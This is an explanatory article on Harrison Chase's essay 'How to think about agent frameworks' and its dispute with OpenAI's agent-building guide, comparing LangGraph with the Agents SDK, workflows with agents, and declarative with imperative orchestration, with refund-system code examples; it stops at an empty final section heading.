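# Harrison Chase's "How to think about agent frameworks" and its dispute with OpenAI

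## Agents, workflows and the OpenAI passage that started the dispute

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a program in which an LLM calls software tools in a loop, and the LLM's output determines what the program does next and when it stops. Many developers start from a framework, a library of ready-made code for calling models, running tools and keeping track of a conversation.

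In April 2025 OpenAI published *A practical guide to building agents*, a 33-page manual for teams building their first agent. Ivor's *OpenAI's Agent building guide*, a summary on the programmers' site DEV Community, gives the date as 17 April. In a boxed passage, OpenAI criticised frameworks that make developers lay out a system's steps as a graph, a diagram of boxes connected by arrows. LangChain makes a framework of that kind called LangGraph. Three days after the guide came out, LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, published a long reply, *How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025), in which he called OpenAI's take "misguided" and admitted that it had at first made him angry.

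The dispute matters because the choice of framework affects how much of a system's behaviour the developer fixes in advance and how much the model chooses while it runs. Suppose a shop wants to automate refunds. A developer can write out the procedure: look up the order, check the date, pay small refunds and send the rest to a clerk. Or the developer can give a model the order database, a payment tool and a page of policy, and let it decide how to handle each request. The written procedure treats similar cases the same way but fails on cases nobody foresaw. The model may handle those unforeseen cases, but it may also refund someone it shouldn't.

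### The tool-calling loop

All agents of this kind rely on a simple mechanism. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a page of the company's developer documentation, describes it in five steps, using a question about the weather as the example.

1. The application sends the model the question "what is the weather in Paris?" together with a description of a tool, `get_weather`, which takes a location.
2. The model returns a structured request containing the tool's name and the argument "Paris".
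3. The application runs the weather code with that argument. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The application sends the model the question, the tool description and the request again, now with the result added: 25 degrees.
5. The model answers in words, or requests another tool, in which case the application goes back to step 3.

An agent is a program that keeps repeating this with no person in between. In OpenAI's library for building agents, the Agents SDK (software development kit), a component called the runner does the repeating. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the runner stops when the model returns text of the expected type and no tool requests. If the model requests tools, the runner executes them, appends the results and calls the model again. The model can also request a handoff, which passes control of the conversation to another agent, and the loop continues with that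 agent. The developer can cap the number of turns, and the runner raises an error if the agent exceeds the cap.

This code doesn't fix the order in which the tools run. The developer influences the order mostly through the context, which is everything the model reads at each step: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the results so far.

### Workflows and agents

In December 2024 the software developer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. In a piece titled *Building effective agents*, he made an exception for an article of the same name by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Both sides of the later dispute can be stated in the Anthropic article's terms.

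Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Schluntz and Zhang, divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. In routing, which is one of their workflows, a first model call sorts a customer's message into general question, refund request or technical problem, and ordinary code then sends it to the prompt and tools written for that category. The developer decides in advance what the categories are and what happens to the messages in each.

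The line between workflows and agents isn't sharp. In one design, a central model decides how to split a task into subtasks and gives them to other models. Schluntz and Zhang class this as a workflow, even though the model already chooses much of what happens.

Schluntz and Zhang advise using the simplest design that works, which may be a single model call. They recommend workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability and consistency matter, and agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. They are also wary of frameworks, because the extra layers of code can hide the actual prompts and responses and make faults harder to find. They suggest that developers start by calling the model directly. Anthropic sells access to models, so this advice doesn't hurt its business, but it doesn't promote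 a rival library either.

### Declarative and imperative code

Programmers draw another distinction, which has to do with how they write a program down. Imperative code spells out the steps in order, with branches and loops. This fragment checks a document and analyses it only if the check calls for it:

```python
report = check(document)
if report["needs_analysis"]:
    result = analyse(report)
else:
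    result = summarise(report)
```

In declarative code the developer describes a structure up front and leaves an engine to run it. The same job, sketched as a graph in the manner of LangGraph, looks like this:

```python
graph.add_node("check", check)
graph.add_node("analyse", analyse)
graph.add_node("summarise", summarise)
graph.add_conditional_edges("check", choose_next)
```

The nodes are units of work, and the edges are the permitted moves between them. `choose_next` is a short, ordinary function that reads the outcome of the check and returns the name of the next node to run.

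LangGraph supports both styles through two APIs (an API is a set of commands that a library offers to programmers). LangChain's *Choosing between Graph and Functional APIs* describes the Graph API as declarative and the Functional API as imperative, and the same engine runs both.

Both fragments above are workflows in Anthropic's sense, because the developer set the two possible routes. A developer can also write an agent in either style. The tool-calling loop is a `while` loop in imperative code, and in a graph it is one node for the model, one for the tools, and an edge leading back. So whether code is declarative and whether a system is an agent are separate questions, and much of the argument over OpenAI's passage is about whether OpenAI treated them as one.

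### What the two companies sell

LangChain started in autumn 2022 as an open-source Python package that Chase wrote as a side project. By summer 2023 it was drawing a lot of complaints. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls that the high-level interfaces that made it quick to get started got in the way when people tried to adapt them for production. In response, the company launched LangGraph, also open source, in early 2024 to give developers more control. LangSmith, the company's commercial product, is a platform where teams trace, test and deploy their agents. It works with any framework or none.

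LangChain was worth $1.25 billion in its October 2025 funding round. *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026) reported the next one in November 2026. LangChain will use the new money to expand LangSmith, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026). It therefore has reason to want developers to believe that agents are hard to build and need good tooling, whichever company's model they use.

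OpenAI charges for the use of its models by the token, a small piece of text. It announced the Agents SDK in *New tools for building agents* (2025) on 11 March 2025, five weeks before the guide. The SDK is an open-source library that replaced an experimental one called Swarm. It works with other companies' models if they offer a compatible interface, so it does not lock developers in to OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI earns money when agents run on its models and tools, so it benefits from a library that makes them the easiest choice.

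*OpenAI Agents SDK* (Willison, 2025) describes the library's agent as a class, or reusable code template, that sets up a model with instructions and access to particular tools. The class hides the loop, which the runner handles. Chase calls such a ready-made class an agent abstraction.

### OpenAI's guide

OpenAI's guide opens by defining agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Chase found this definition vague, and Willison (2025), in *OpenAI API*, had called nearly the same wording "somewhat mushy" when OpenAI used it in March. The guide then gives more exact requirements. The model must control how the work proceeds, recognise when it is complete, and be able to stop and return control to the user after a failure. It must also choose its tools according to the state of the task, within limits the developer sets. A simple chatbot or a program that labels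 reviews as positive or negative does not qualify.

OpenAI uses "workflow" to mean any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, such as booking a table or settling a complaint, and "agent" to mean something that carries out workflows. Anthropic uses "workflow" to mean the alternative to an agent.

OpenAI recommends agents for decisions that need judgement, such as approving refunds, for rule sets that have become too complicated to maintain, and for tasks that depend on reading documents or talking to people. In its example of payment fraud, a conventional rules engine works through a checklist, while an agent can weigh context and notice a suspicious pattern that breaks no rule. Like Anthropic, OpenAI advises developers to make sure that their case fits before they commit to an agent. Otherwise, it says, "a deterministic solution may suffice", meaning ordinary software that follows the same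 rules every time.

In the guide, an agent consists of a model, tools and instructions. OpenAI advises building the first version with the most capable model available, measuring how well it does, and then trying cheaper models to see whether their results are still acceptable. It also advises getting as much as possible out of a single agent before adding more, and splitting when the prompt is full of if-then conditions or the model keeps picking the wrong tool. Overlap between tools does more harm than their number, since some teams manage with more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 similar ones.

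OpenAI describes two patterns for systems with several agents. In the manager pattern, one agent keeps control and calls the others as tools. For example, a manager asked to translate "hello" into Spanish, French and Italian calls three translation agents and assembles their answers. In the decentralised pattern, the agents are peers that hand off conversations to each other. For example, a triage agent receives a customer's question about a late delivery and passes the whole conversation to an order-management agent, which deals with the customer from then on.

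OpenAI describes both patterns as graphs, with agents as the nodes and tool calls or handoffs as the edges, but it objects to making the developer define the graph first.

### The boxed passage

The box is on page 20, between the two patterns, under the heading "Declarative vs non-declarative graphs". It is four sentences long, and OpenAI names no competitor in it. But Chase took it as a criticism of his product, LangGraph, which he acknowledged most people would describe as declarative.

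OpenAI begins by saying that declarative frameworks require developers to "explicitly define every branch, loop, and conditional in the workflow upfront", using nodes and edges. It defines nodes as agents and edges as "deterministic or dynamic handoffs". This is roughly right about the structure of a graph, which does list the possible moves in advance, but defining nodes as agents is too narrow. In LangChain's own examples, a node can be a plain function that fetches the news or the weather without using a model.

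OpenAI grants that graphs are good for "visual clarity", but its main complaint is that the approach "can quickly become cumbersome and challenging" as workflows become more dynamic and complex. It gives no example of a graph that went wrong and doesn't compare the same system built both ways. LangChain gives developers close to the opposite advice. It recommends the graph for work with many decision points or parallel branches and the imperative style for simple, linear jobs, and it suggests moving from imperative code to a graph when a workflow "grows complex". It doesn't measure anything either. OpenAI's complaint is stronger for dynamic workflows than for complex ones, since nobody can draw in detail a sequence of steps that depends on what turns up along the way. Chase would argue hardest over whether that is an objection to graphs or only to fixing the steps beforehand in any notation.

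OpenAI next objects that developers often have to learn "specialized domain-specific languages". A domain-specific language is made for one kind of job, as SQL is for querying databases. LangGraph users write Python or TypeScript, which are general-purpose languages, so the objection applies only in the looser sense that they have to learn the library's own commands and concepts.

The second half of the box describes OpenAI's Agents SDK, which takes a "more flexible, code-first approach". Developers express their logic with "familiar programming constructs" and need not define the entire graph first. OpenAI concludes that this makes orchestration (deciding which step runs next and what information passes to it) more dynamic and adaptable. The guide's own code partly supports this. In the customer-service example, the developer writes no rule for when the triage agent should transfer a customer,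 because the model decides that. But the developer does give the triage agent a list of the three agents it may hand over to, which defines the edges of a small graph in advance.

The web version of OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* still had the boxed passage, word for word, in June 2026, although someone had since fixed a faulty timestamp in one of the code samples. In September 2026 OpenAI was still directing developers who wanted to build a "code-first agent app" to the Agents SDK, by then alongside a managed service that runs the loop for them.

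## Chase's argument about context and control, and the comparison table

Chase answers OpenAI's boxed passage late in his essay, after explaining what makes agents hard to build and what a framework should do about it. He starts with reliability. He argues that almost anyone can build a prototype that looks good on Twitter, but that turning it into something a business can depend on takes a lot of work.

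He supports this with LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024), a survey of more than 1,300 engineers, product managers and executives. One question was "What is your biggest limitation of putting more agents in production?" Performance quality came first, more than twice as significant as cost or safety. Among companies with fewer than 100 people, 45.8% named quality as a primary concern and 22.4% named cost, the next biggest concern.

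LangChain repeated the survey between 18 November and 2 December 2025 and got a similar result. In *State of Agent Engineering*, which draws on 1,340 responses, about a third of respondents named quality as their main obstacle. Slow agent responses came second at 20%. The share of respondents with agents in production had risen from 51% to 57%.

These were open surveys by a company with a product to sell, and around 60% of respondents in each round worked in technology. Many of the 2025 respondents, describing the agents they used every day, mentioned ones they had built on LangChain or LangGraph. Still, the finding that quality is the main barrier is believable, and it held up over two rounds. The surveys don't establish why quality falls short, because LangChain reported no question about causes. The closest evidence comes from written comments in 2025, in which the largest organisations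 named hallucinations and inconsistent output as their biggest difficulties, and many also mentioned trouble managing context. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study, makes a similar distinction when it groups LangChain's 2024 survey with commercial research on "motivations and challenges" and offers its own work as the first technical account of how people build the agents they run.

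### Why Chase blames the context

Chase's explanation of poor quality is short. Agents perform badly because the LLM makes mistakes, and it makes mistakes either because the model isn't good enough or because it received the wrong context. In LangChain's experience, he writes, the context is "very frequently" to blame. He gives six causes:

- system messages (the developer's standing instructions) that are incomplete or too short
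- vague input from the user
- no access to the right tools
- poor descriptions of the tools
- failure to pass in the right context
- badly formatted responses from tools

Suppose the shop's refund agent looks up an order and the tool returns the delivery date as 03/04/2025. The shop means 3 April, but the model reads it as 4 March, concludes that the 30-day limit has passed and refuses the refund. The rest of the model's reasoning is sound, and the developer can fix the fault by having the tool write out the month.

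Chase doesn't count failures by cause, so his claim rests only on LangChain's experience. The two causes are also hard to separate. A stronger model might have noticed that the date was ambiguous and checked it against the order number, so the same failure could be blamed on the model. But Chase's emphasis still makes practical sense, because most developers can't improve the model but any of them can quickly rewrite a tool description. In LangChain's 2025 survey, 57% of organisations weren't fine-tuning a model (training it further on their own examples).

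The list also mixes problems a framework can affect with problems it can't. For example, a framework can't make a customer's question less vague or write the shop's refund policy. A framework matters most when it adds its own text to the prompt, decides how much of the conversation to keep, or controls how tool descriptions and results reach the model. Chase says any framework that makes it harder to control exactly what the LLM receives "is just getting in your way".

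For Chase, getting the context right means both controlling the text that goes into the model and running the steps that produce that text, such as fetching the order before asking the model to judge the refund. Because those steps are included, an argument about prompts becomes an argument about orchestration. Some of this work has since become routine. Chase (2026), in *New context engineering challenges in late 2026*, counts summarising long conversations and moving bulky tool results out of the context among the standard solutions, but regards deciding what an agent should remember as an open problem.

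### Predictability, agency, floors and ceilings

Chase would rather ask how agentic a system is than whether it is an agent, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Andrew Ng. He writes that nearly all the systems LangChain sees in production combine workflows and agents. A workflow makes it easy to supply the right context because the developer decides how data moves from one step to the next. As the model takes over more of those decisions, the system becomes less predictable. Some businesses can't accept that, because of regulation or because their users need to trust the system.

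Chase says that predictability and reliability are not quite the same thing, though they often go together in practice. A program that rejects every refund request after 30 days is perfectly predictable, but it makes the wrong decision when the parcel took 40 days to arrive.

In *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity* (2024), Microsoft engineers who build LLM systems with the company's large customers reported "wide swings in accuracy and latency" from agents, since one request could trigger many model calls or run the same tools in a different order. With a fixed series of components, they could test and improve each one separately. Some recent customers had ruled out agentic designs altogether as too risky. This account fits Chase's trade-off well, though the engineers gave no figures and were working with the models of 2024.

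Chase doesn't think a developer has to choose one or the other for the whole system. He suggests taking the workflow diagrams in Anthropic's article and replacing the model calls with agents. In the shop, a fixed first step could sort messages into refunds, deliveries and complaints, and a separate agent could deal with each kind. The sorting stays predictable, and each agent can still handle an odd request. He writes that this blend is often the most reliable.

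To compare frameworks, Chase borrows the image of a room's floor and ceiling. A low floor means beginners can get started easily, and a high ceiling means experts can build advanced systems without outgrowing the framework. The best combination is a low floor and a high ceiling, and Chase introduces it that way. But the subheading over the passage reads "High floor, low ceiling", which would describe a framework that is hard to learn and too limited for advanced work.

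| Kind of framework | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow framework | High: developers write much of the logic themselves | High |
| Agent framework | Low: a ready-made class does most of the work | Low |
| LangGraph, as Chase describes its aim | Low: it includes ready-made agents | High: developers can get at the layer beneath |

The placings are Chase's own judgement. He doesn't report how long developers took to learn each kind, or which projects had to abandon one.

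### The case against agent abstractions

The low ceiling comes from the agent abstraction, the ready-made class that hides the loop. Chase describes how such classes grow. They start with a prompt, a model and some tools, and then their makers add a few parameters, and a few more, until a long list of settings controls behaviour that the developer can't see. An invented example shows the problem:

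```python
agent = Agent(
    model="some-model",
    instructions="Handle refund requests.",
    tools=[look_up_order, pay_refund],
    max_history=20,
    summarise_old_messages=True,
    retry_failed_tools=2,
)
```

Suppose a customer says in the first message that a vase arrived broken, and after 25 messages the agent refuses the refund because the customer "gave no reason". The class may have summarised the early messages and left out the broken vase. The developer has to see what the model received at that step to find out, and has to change how the class writes summaries to prevent it. If no parameter covers that, the developer has to edit the library's source code. Good tracing tools would show what the model received, but they wouldn't let the developer change how the class writes summaries.

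Chase admits that LangChain made this mistake too. One of its first abstractions, two years before the essay, was an agent class that took a model, a prompt and tools. "It didn't provide enough control back then, and it doesn't now," he writes.

Customers had told Chase this. Octomind, a company that uses agents to write and repair automated tests for web applications, ran LangChain in production for more than 12 months before removing it in 2024. In *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*, Octomind engineer Fabian Both compares two programs that translate a word into Italian. The version using OpenAI's own package needs one class and one function call, while the LangChain version needs three classes and four calls. Octomind concedes that this is a toy example, but its real difficulties were the kind Chase describes. Its developers wanted to change which tools an agent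 could use, depending on business rules and on what the model had just produced. LangChain gave them no way to observe the agent's state from outside, so they cut the feature down to what the library allowed. They were also spending as much time understanding and debugging LangChain as building their product.

According to Plushcap's *Octomind Hacker News data*, the Octomind post reached the programmers' forum Hacker News on 20 June 2024 and collected 480 points. In the thread, an intern described digging through five layers of abstraction to change a tiny detail. Chase joined in, called the post level-headed, and agreed that the first version of LangChain "absolutely abstracted away too much". He said LangGraph was meant to replace LangChain's old agent class. Some commenters doubted that would help. One developer who had spent a month with LangGraph called it a fancy and limited version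 of the if-statements that programming languages already have. Another blamed agents themselves. This developer's team had tried using author, researcher and editor agents to produce content, and found it easier to write three prompts in sequence with an explicit loop around them.

Microsoft's engineers provide the evidence closest to Chase's point about context. They found it hard to change LangChain's default agent prompts and the way the library presented tool descriptions to the model. A newer version had already fixed some of their problems, but not all.

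These complaints support Chase's diagnosis better than his remedy. Octomind dropped frameworks altogether instead of moving to a lower-level one, and concluded that most applications need only a way to call the model, functions for it to use, a database for searching documents, and a tool for monitoring. The complaints are also about LangChain, not OpenAI's Agents SDK, which did not exist until March 2025. So when Chase says the SDK has the same fault, he is reasoning from the resemblance between the two classes.

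Chase would keep agent abstractions because they make it easier to get started. He compares the good ones to Keras, a library for building neural networks in a few lines of code. Keras became popular as a simple layer over TensorFlow, a more detailed library that programmers could use directly when Keras wasn't enough. LangChain similarly built its newer agent classes on top of LangGraph, so developers who outgrow a class can work in LangGraph directly without starting again.

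### How LangGraph runs, pauses and rewinds a system

Some edges in a LangGraph graph are fixed and always lead to the same node. Others are conditional and run a function, like `choose_next` in the earlier example, to pick the destination. While the system runs, LangGraph keeps a state, a record of the messages and results so far, and saves it. The shop's refund system could work like this:

1. A customer asks for $400 back. The first node looks up the order and adds it to the state. It doesn't use a model.
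2. A fixed edge leads to a second node, where a model reads the request, the order and the refund policy and proposes an amount.
3. A conditional edge checks the amount. Under $50, the run goes straight to payment. Otherwise it goes to a clerk.
4. The run stops and waits for the clerk. Because LangGraph has saved the state, the program can shut down in the meantime.
5. The next morning the clerk approves the $400, changes it to $300 or turns it down, and the run resumes from the saved state.

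Here the developer wrote the rule in step 3. The deciding function can also follow the model's output, so that the model chooses the route. This is what Chase means when he writes that a graph's structure is declarative while the path through it "can be completely dynamic".

The clerk's part is an example of human-in-the-loop, where a person takes part while the system is running. The person might answer a question, approve a tool call, or edit its arguments before the tool runs. In what Chase calls human-on-the-loop, a person reviews the steps of a finished run, goes back to an earlier one, changes something and runs the system again from there. If the shop's manager finds that the model misread the policy, the manager can return to the point before step 2, correct the wording and see what the model proposes. LangChain calls this "time travel". It restores only the saved state, so it doesn't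 reverse a payment the shop has already made to the customer.

LangChain's 2024 survey showed clear demand for the first kind of control. Very few respondents let their agents read, write and delete freely. Most gave them read-only tools or required a person's approval for significant actions such as deleting data.

None of this requires a graph. A program written as an ordinary loop can also save its state before each tool call and wait for approval, and LangGraph's imperative interface runs on the same engine as its graphs. Chase is defending a good runtime here, the layer that runs a system and saves its progress. A developer could agree with all of it and still dislike graphs as much as OpenAI does.

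### The other features, and when to do without a framework

Chase lists several more things that he thinks a framework should provide:

- short-term memory, which stores a conversation so that the user can continue it
- long-term memory, which carries information from one conversation to another
- streaming, which shows the user text and progress while a slow agent is still working
- debugging and observability, which let developers inspect each step and exactly what went into and came out of the model
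- fault tolerance, which lets a system retry a failed step or recover after a crash
- optimisation, which adjusts an agent automatically against a set of test cases

LangGraph provides all of these except the last, though for debugging it connects to LangSmith, LangChain's paid product. Chase says LangGraph doesn't offer optimisation and names DSPy, a rival library, as the best choice for it. Debugging follows most directly from his argument, because developers can't correct context they can't see. Many teams seem to agree, as 62% of organisations in LangChain's 2025 survey could trace an agent's individual steps and tool calls.

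Chase argues that all of these features are useful for both workflows and agents, so the case for a framework doesn't depend on which one a developer is building. In his view, most agent frameworks offer little besides the abstraction.

He also accepts that developers can do without a framework if their application doesn't need all these features or they would rather build them themselves. He says short-term memory isn't terribly complicated, but human-on-the-loop controls and monitoring designed for LLMs take more work. So a small tool that summarises one document at a time has little to gain from LangGraph, while a refund system that waits overnight for a clerk could benefit a good deal from something like it.

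### The comparison table

Chase turned these ideas into a spreadsheet and linked to it at the end of the essay. The spreadsheet lists twelve frameworks: OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK, LangChain, CrewAI, LlamaIndex, Agno, Mastra, Pydantic AI, AutoGen, Temporal, smolagents and DSPy. They are a mixed group. Temporal, for instance, is a general system for keeping long-running programs going after failures, and Chase calls it a traditional framework for distributed applications.

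The table compares the frameworks by whether each is a flexible orchestration layer or only an agent abstraction, whether the orchestration layer, if there is one, is declarative, and which features the framework provides besides agent abstractions. Chase wrote that he had tried to be as impartial as possible. He asked for feedback on Twitter, received a lot of it, and invited readers to report mistakes and missing frameworks so he could keep the spreadsheet up to date.

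LangChain has an obvious stake in the comparison, which affects the choice of dimensions more than the entries in the table. Readers can check and dispute an entry, such as whether a framework supports streaming, more easily than they can object to a missing column. Chase's dimensions follow from his own account of what a framework is for, which LangChain also had in mind when it built LangGraph. They omit how long a library takes to learn and how many other packages it brings with it, both of which matter to developers. In 2024, Microsoft's engineers counted 90 dependencies for the main LangChain package and worried about the security of each one.

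Independent readers were kinder about the table. *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph*, published in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, praised it as a "remarkably fair shopping list" of features, but noted that Chase had "obvious skin in the game". In the comments, one reader asked about n8n, a workflow automation tool that the table left out. Another wanted to add safety checks, testing, and monitoring of cost and time.

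LangChain still ranks its competitors. Its *The best AI agent frameworks in 2026* compares seven frameworks, and the first recommendation in the summary is LangChain, paired with LangGraph for more complex systems. The criteria include support for observability, which LangChain sells.

*Top 10+ Agentic Orchestration Frameworks & Tools* (Şipi, updated in November 2026) reports an outside test in which 13 frameworks each ran the same five-agent trip-planning workflow 100 times. Ten of them cost about $1.40 to $1.70 per thousand runs and took about 12 to 14 seconds per run. LangGraph was among the cheapest, but took about a second longer than the fastest group, which included OpenAI's Agents SDK. On a task like this, most developers could ignore cost and speed when choosing between the two. The test didn't measure how easily a developer can see and change what each agent reads, which Chase cares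 about most.

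## The line-by-line reply to OpenAI and how developers received it

Near the end of his essay, Chase returns to OpenAI's boxed passage and answers it phrase by phrase. He says OpenAI relied on "false dichotomies" to make its one abstraction look more valuable than it is. In his view, it ran together three separate questions:

- whether developers declare a program's structure or write out its steps in ordinary code
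- whether a library gives them an orchestration layer or only a ready-made agent class
- whether the finished system is a workflow, an agent or a mixture

OpenAI's passage associates graphs with fixed procedures and OpenAI's own library with code and flexibility, so the library seems to be the only choice for a reader who wants an adaptable agent.

Chase's reading is mostly fair. OpenAI objects to defining "the entire graph upfront", which is about notation, and to using graphs for "dynamic" work, which is about how much the model decides. But OpenAI says a graph's edges can be "deterministic or dynamic", so it wasn't claiming that every declared graph has a fixed path.

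Chase says declarative frameworks have benefits and downsides, and that programmers will probably never stop arguing about them. He calls LangGraph "kind of a blend" rather than purely declarative, because developers declare how the nodes connect but write the nodes as ordinary functions. He recommends the declarative interface but accepts that it "is not for everyone".

He also rejects what he says is a common comparison of LangGraph to TensorFlow and the Agents SDK to PyTorch. TensorFlow and PyTorch are both libraries for building neural networks. In early TensorFlow, programmers described a whole calculation as a graph and then ran it. PyTorch runs each operation as the program reaches it, so programmers can use normal loops and inspect results along the way. The comparison is unflattering to LangGraph because TensorFlow's makers adopted PyTorch's style as their default in 2019.

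Chase calls the comparison with PyTorch "just incorrect". He argues that the Agents SDK, CrewAI and the original LangChain are neither declarative nor imperative, because they supply a class with the logic hidden inside and don't really orchestrate anything. He is right that a single SDK agent has little in common with PyTorch. The developer lists a name, instructions and tools, and the runner does the rest. This is closer to declaring a structure than to writing out steps. The comparison works better for programs with several agents, because developers can connect those in plain Python.

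### A refund request as a graph

Chase's strongest reply is that a declared graph can be as dynamic as an agent in OpenAI's library. LangChain demonstrates this in its documentation with an arithmetic agent that has two nodes, one for the model and one for the tools. The same design works for the shop's refunds:

```python
def next_step(state):
    if state["messages"][-1].tool_calls:
        return "tools"
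    return END

graph.add_node("model", call_model)
graph.add_node("tools", run_tools)
graph.add_edge(START, "model")
graph.add_conditional_edges("model", next_step)
graph.add_edge("tools", "model")
```

`START` and `END` mark where a run begins and finishes, and `next_step` ends the run once the model stops requesting tools.

Suppose the agent can search orders, read the refund policy and pay refunds. One customer gives an order number and asks whether it's too late to return a lamp. The model looks up the order, reads the policy and answers. Another customer writes that a vase arrived broken, but it was a present, so they have no order number. The model searches by the customer's address and finds nothing, so it tries the name of the sister who sent the vase. Then it reads the policy on damaged goods, pays the refund and writes a reply.

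The developer planned neither route. OpenAI says declarative frameworks make developers define every branch, loop and conditional in advance. But this developer defined only one loop and one condition, and neither refers to refunds. LangChain's documentation also shows the arithmetic agent written as an ordinary `while` loop, and the model has the same freedom in both versions.

In early documentation for LangGraph, LangChain already described the tool's main use as adding loops to LLM applications, because an agent calls a model repeatedly. The company sent developers who only wanted a one-way graph to another of its products.

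Now suppose the shop's manager decides that a clerk must approve every refund. The developer adds a node for the clerk and changes the function that chooses the next step:

```python
def next_step(state):
    calls = state["messages"][-1].tool_calls
    if not calls:
        return END
    if any(c["name"] == "pay_refund" for c in calls):
        return "clerk"
    return "tools"

graph.add_node("clerk", ask_clerk)
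graph.add_conditional_edges("clerk", after_clerk)
```

When the model calls the refund tool, `ask_clerk` pauses the run and shows the clerk the proposed payment. If the clerk approves, `after_clerk` sends the run to the tools node, which pays the customer. If the clerk refuses, `ask_clerk` adds the refusal to the conversation and the run returns to the model, which can explain the decision or suggest a replacement vase. LangChain describes this approve-or-reject pattern as a common use of pauses in LangGraph.

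The model still decides what to look up and when to propose a refund, but it can't use the payment tool without the clerk's approval. The developer could have written "always ask a clerk before paying" in the prompt instead, but the model might not follow that instruction. The system is a mixture of workflow and agent, which Chase says is what most companies run in production.

The Agents SDK can now do this with less code. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks a tool with `needs_approval=True`. When the model requests that tool, the SDK pauses the run and returns a saved state, which the application can store and resume after somebody decides whether to approve the request. Chase was comparing LangGraph with an earlier version of the SDK, though. The release note *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0* lists human approval as a key change in that version of the Python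 library, which came out after his essay.

### The replies, phrase by phrase

Chase starts with OpenAI's heading, "Declarative vs non-declarative graphs". He finds "non-declarative" misleading because critics of declarative frameworks usually prefer imperative ones, and he says the Agents SDK isn't imperative. He suggests other headings, including "Why agent abstractions are all you need".

This is true of the loop inside a single agent, which the developer never writes. But in the SDK's documentation, *Agent orchestration* describes two ways to coordinate several agents. Developers can let the model plan the work and hand tasks over, or they can orchestrate "via code", and OpenAI gives several examples:

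- One agent sorts a request into a category, and ordinary code picks the next agent.
- A chain of agents researches, outlines, writes, critiques and improves a blog post.
- An agent works in a `while` loop until a second agent accepts the result.
- Several agents run at the same time through `asyncio.gather`, a standard Python function.

All of these are imperative orchestration. Chase could fairly answer that Python does the orchestrating and the SDK only supplies the agents. OpenAI treats this as an advantage and calls the SDK "Python-first" in its overview, meaning that developers connect agents with Python's own features instead of learning new abstractions.

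OpenAI next makes its main complaint, that graphs become "cumbersome and challenging" as workflows grow more dynamic and complex. Chase replies that this is about the choice between workflows and agents, not about declarative code. He gives the same answer to OpenAI's closing phrase about "more dynamic and adaptable agent orchestration". He adds that many workflows don't need that much flexibility, and that OpenAI said so earlier in the guide.

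The refund graph supports his claim about what a graph can express, but it doesn't show how hard a large graph is to maintain. If the shop adds separate procedures for gifts, damaged goods, foreign orders and suspected fraud, the developer has to keep a growing set of nodes and edges consistent. Ordinary code would grow too, and framework makers disagree about which approach handles that growth better. Pydantic's *Multi-agent Applications*, part of the documentation for a framework in Chase's table, ranks applications by complexity and, like LangChain, suggests graphs for the most complex ones.

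OpenAI also says that declarative frameworks often make developers learn "specialized domain-specific languages". Chase answers that the SDK's abstractions are such a language too. He thinks they are worse to learn than LangGraph's because they hide more of the context. Chase stretches the term as far as OpenAI does, since almost any library would count as a language by his definition. But developers do have to learn the SDK's own rules. For instance, its checks on user input run only for the first agent in a chain, so a developer who expects them to cover every agent will leave input to the later ones unchecked.

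The phrase describes some other products better than LangGraph. In Conductor, an open-source tool from Microsoft (2026), developers define multi-agent workflows in YAML, a configuration file format, and write the conditions in Jinja2, a template language. Microsoft argues that many useful workflows have a known structure, and that letting a model direct them adds cost, delay and unpredictability. In his essay, Chase also quotes Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, describing its development kit as using "a declarative programming language". Chase had good reason to object to LangGraph being grouped with such products.

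Chase objects most strongly to "more flexible", which he calls "the opposite of the truth". He writes that the Agents SDK "only lets you do 10% of what you can do with LangGraph", but doesn't explain how he got the number. Developers can write any Python they like around either library, so the figure can't be about what is possible. If it is about ready-made features, it depends on which ones count and how they are weighted. It is best read as an exaggeration. OpenAI has narrowed the gap since April 2025, and its documentation now lists human approval and stored conversations among the SDK's features.

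Chase's other claim, that LangGraph can do everything the Agents SDK can, is more plausible. Two nodes and a conditional edge reproduce the SDK's basic loop, and an edge can serve as a handoff. But a simple agent is harder to write as a graph. A developer building a refund agent needs one class in the SDK, but has to learn about nodes, edges and state to write the graph. LangChain has its own agent classes to spare beginners that work.

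Chase answers the "code-first" and "familiar programming constructs" claims together. He says developers using the SDK write OpenAI's abstractions, while those using LangGraph write a large amount of normal code. Based on OpenAI's documentation, "code-first" is a fair description of the SDK, but it fits LangGraph just as well.

"Familiar" is harder for Chase to dismiss. LangChain's documentation on pausing a graph for human input lists several rules that would surprise a Python programmer. When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the paused node from its first line, not from the line where it stopped. If `ask_clerk` emails the customer to say a colleague is checking the request and then pauses, the customer gets the email again when the clerk answers. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node.

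Some ordinary constructs also cause trouble. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal Python uses for errors. If the developer puts the pause inside a general `try`/`except` block, the block catches it and the graph never receives it. LangChain also warns against using a `while True` loop to keep asking the clerk until the answer is valid, because each new answer makes the program replay all the earlier rounds. It recommends a conditional edge instead. Developers have to follow these rules to be able to shut a program down overnight and continue the next day, and many will think that worthwhile. Even so, the rules partly support OpenAI's point about familiar code.

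Chase is right that OpenAI confused the style of the code with how much freedom the model has. His claim that LangGraph is also the more familiar option is less convincing, and he gives no evidence for his 10% figure.

### How developers responded

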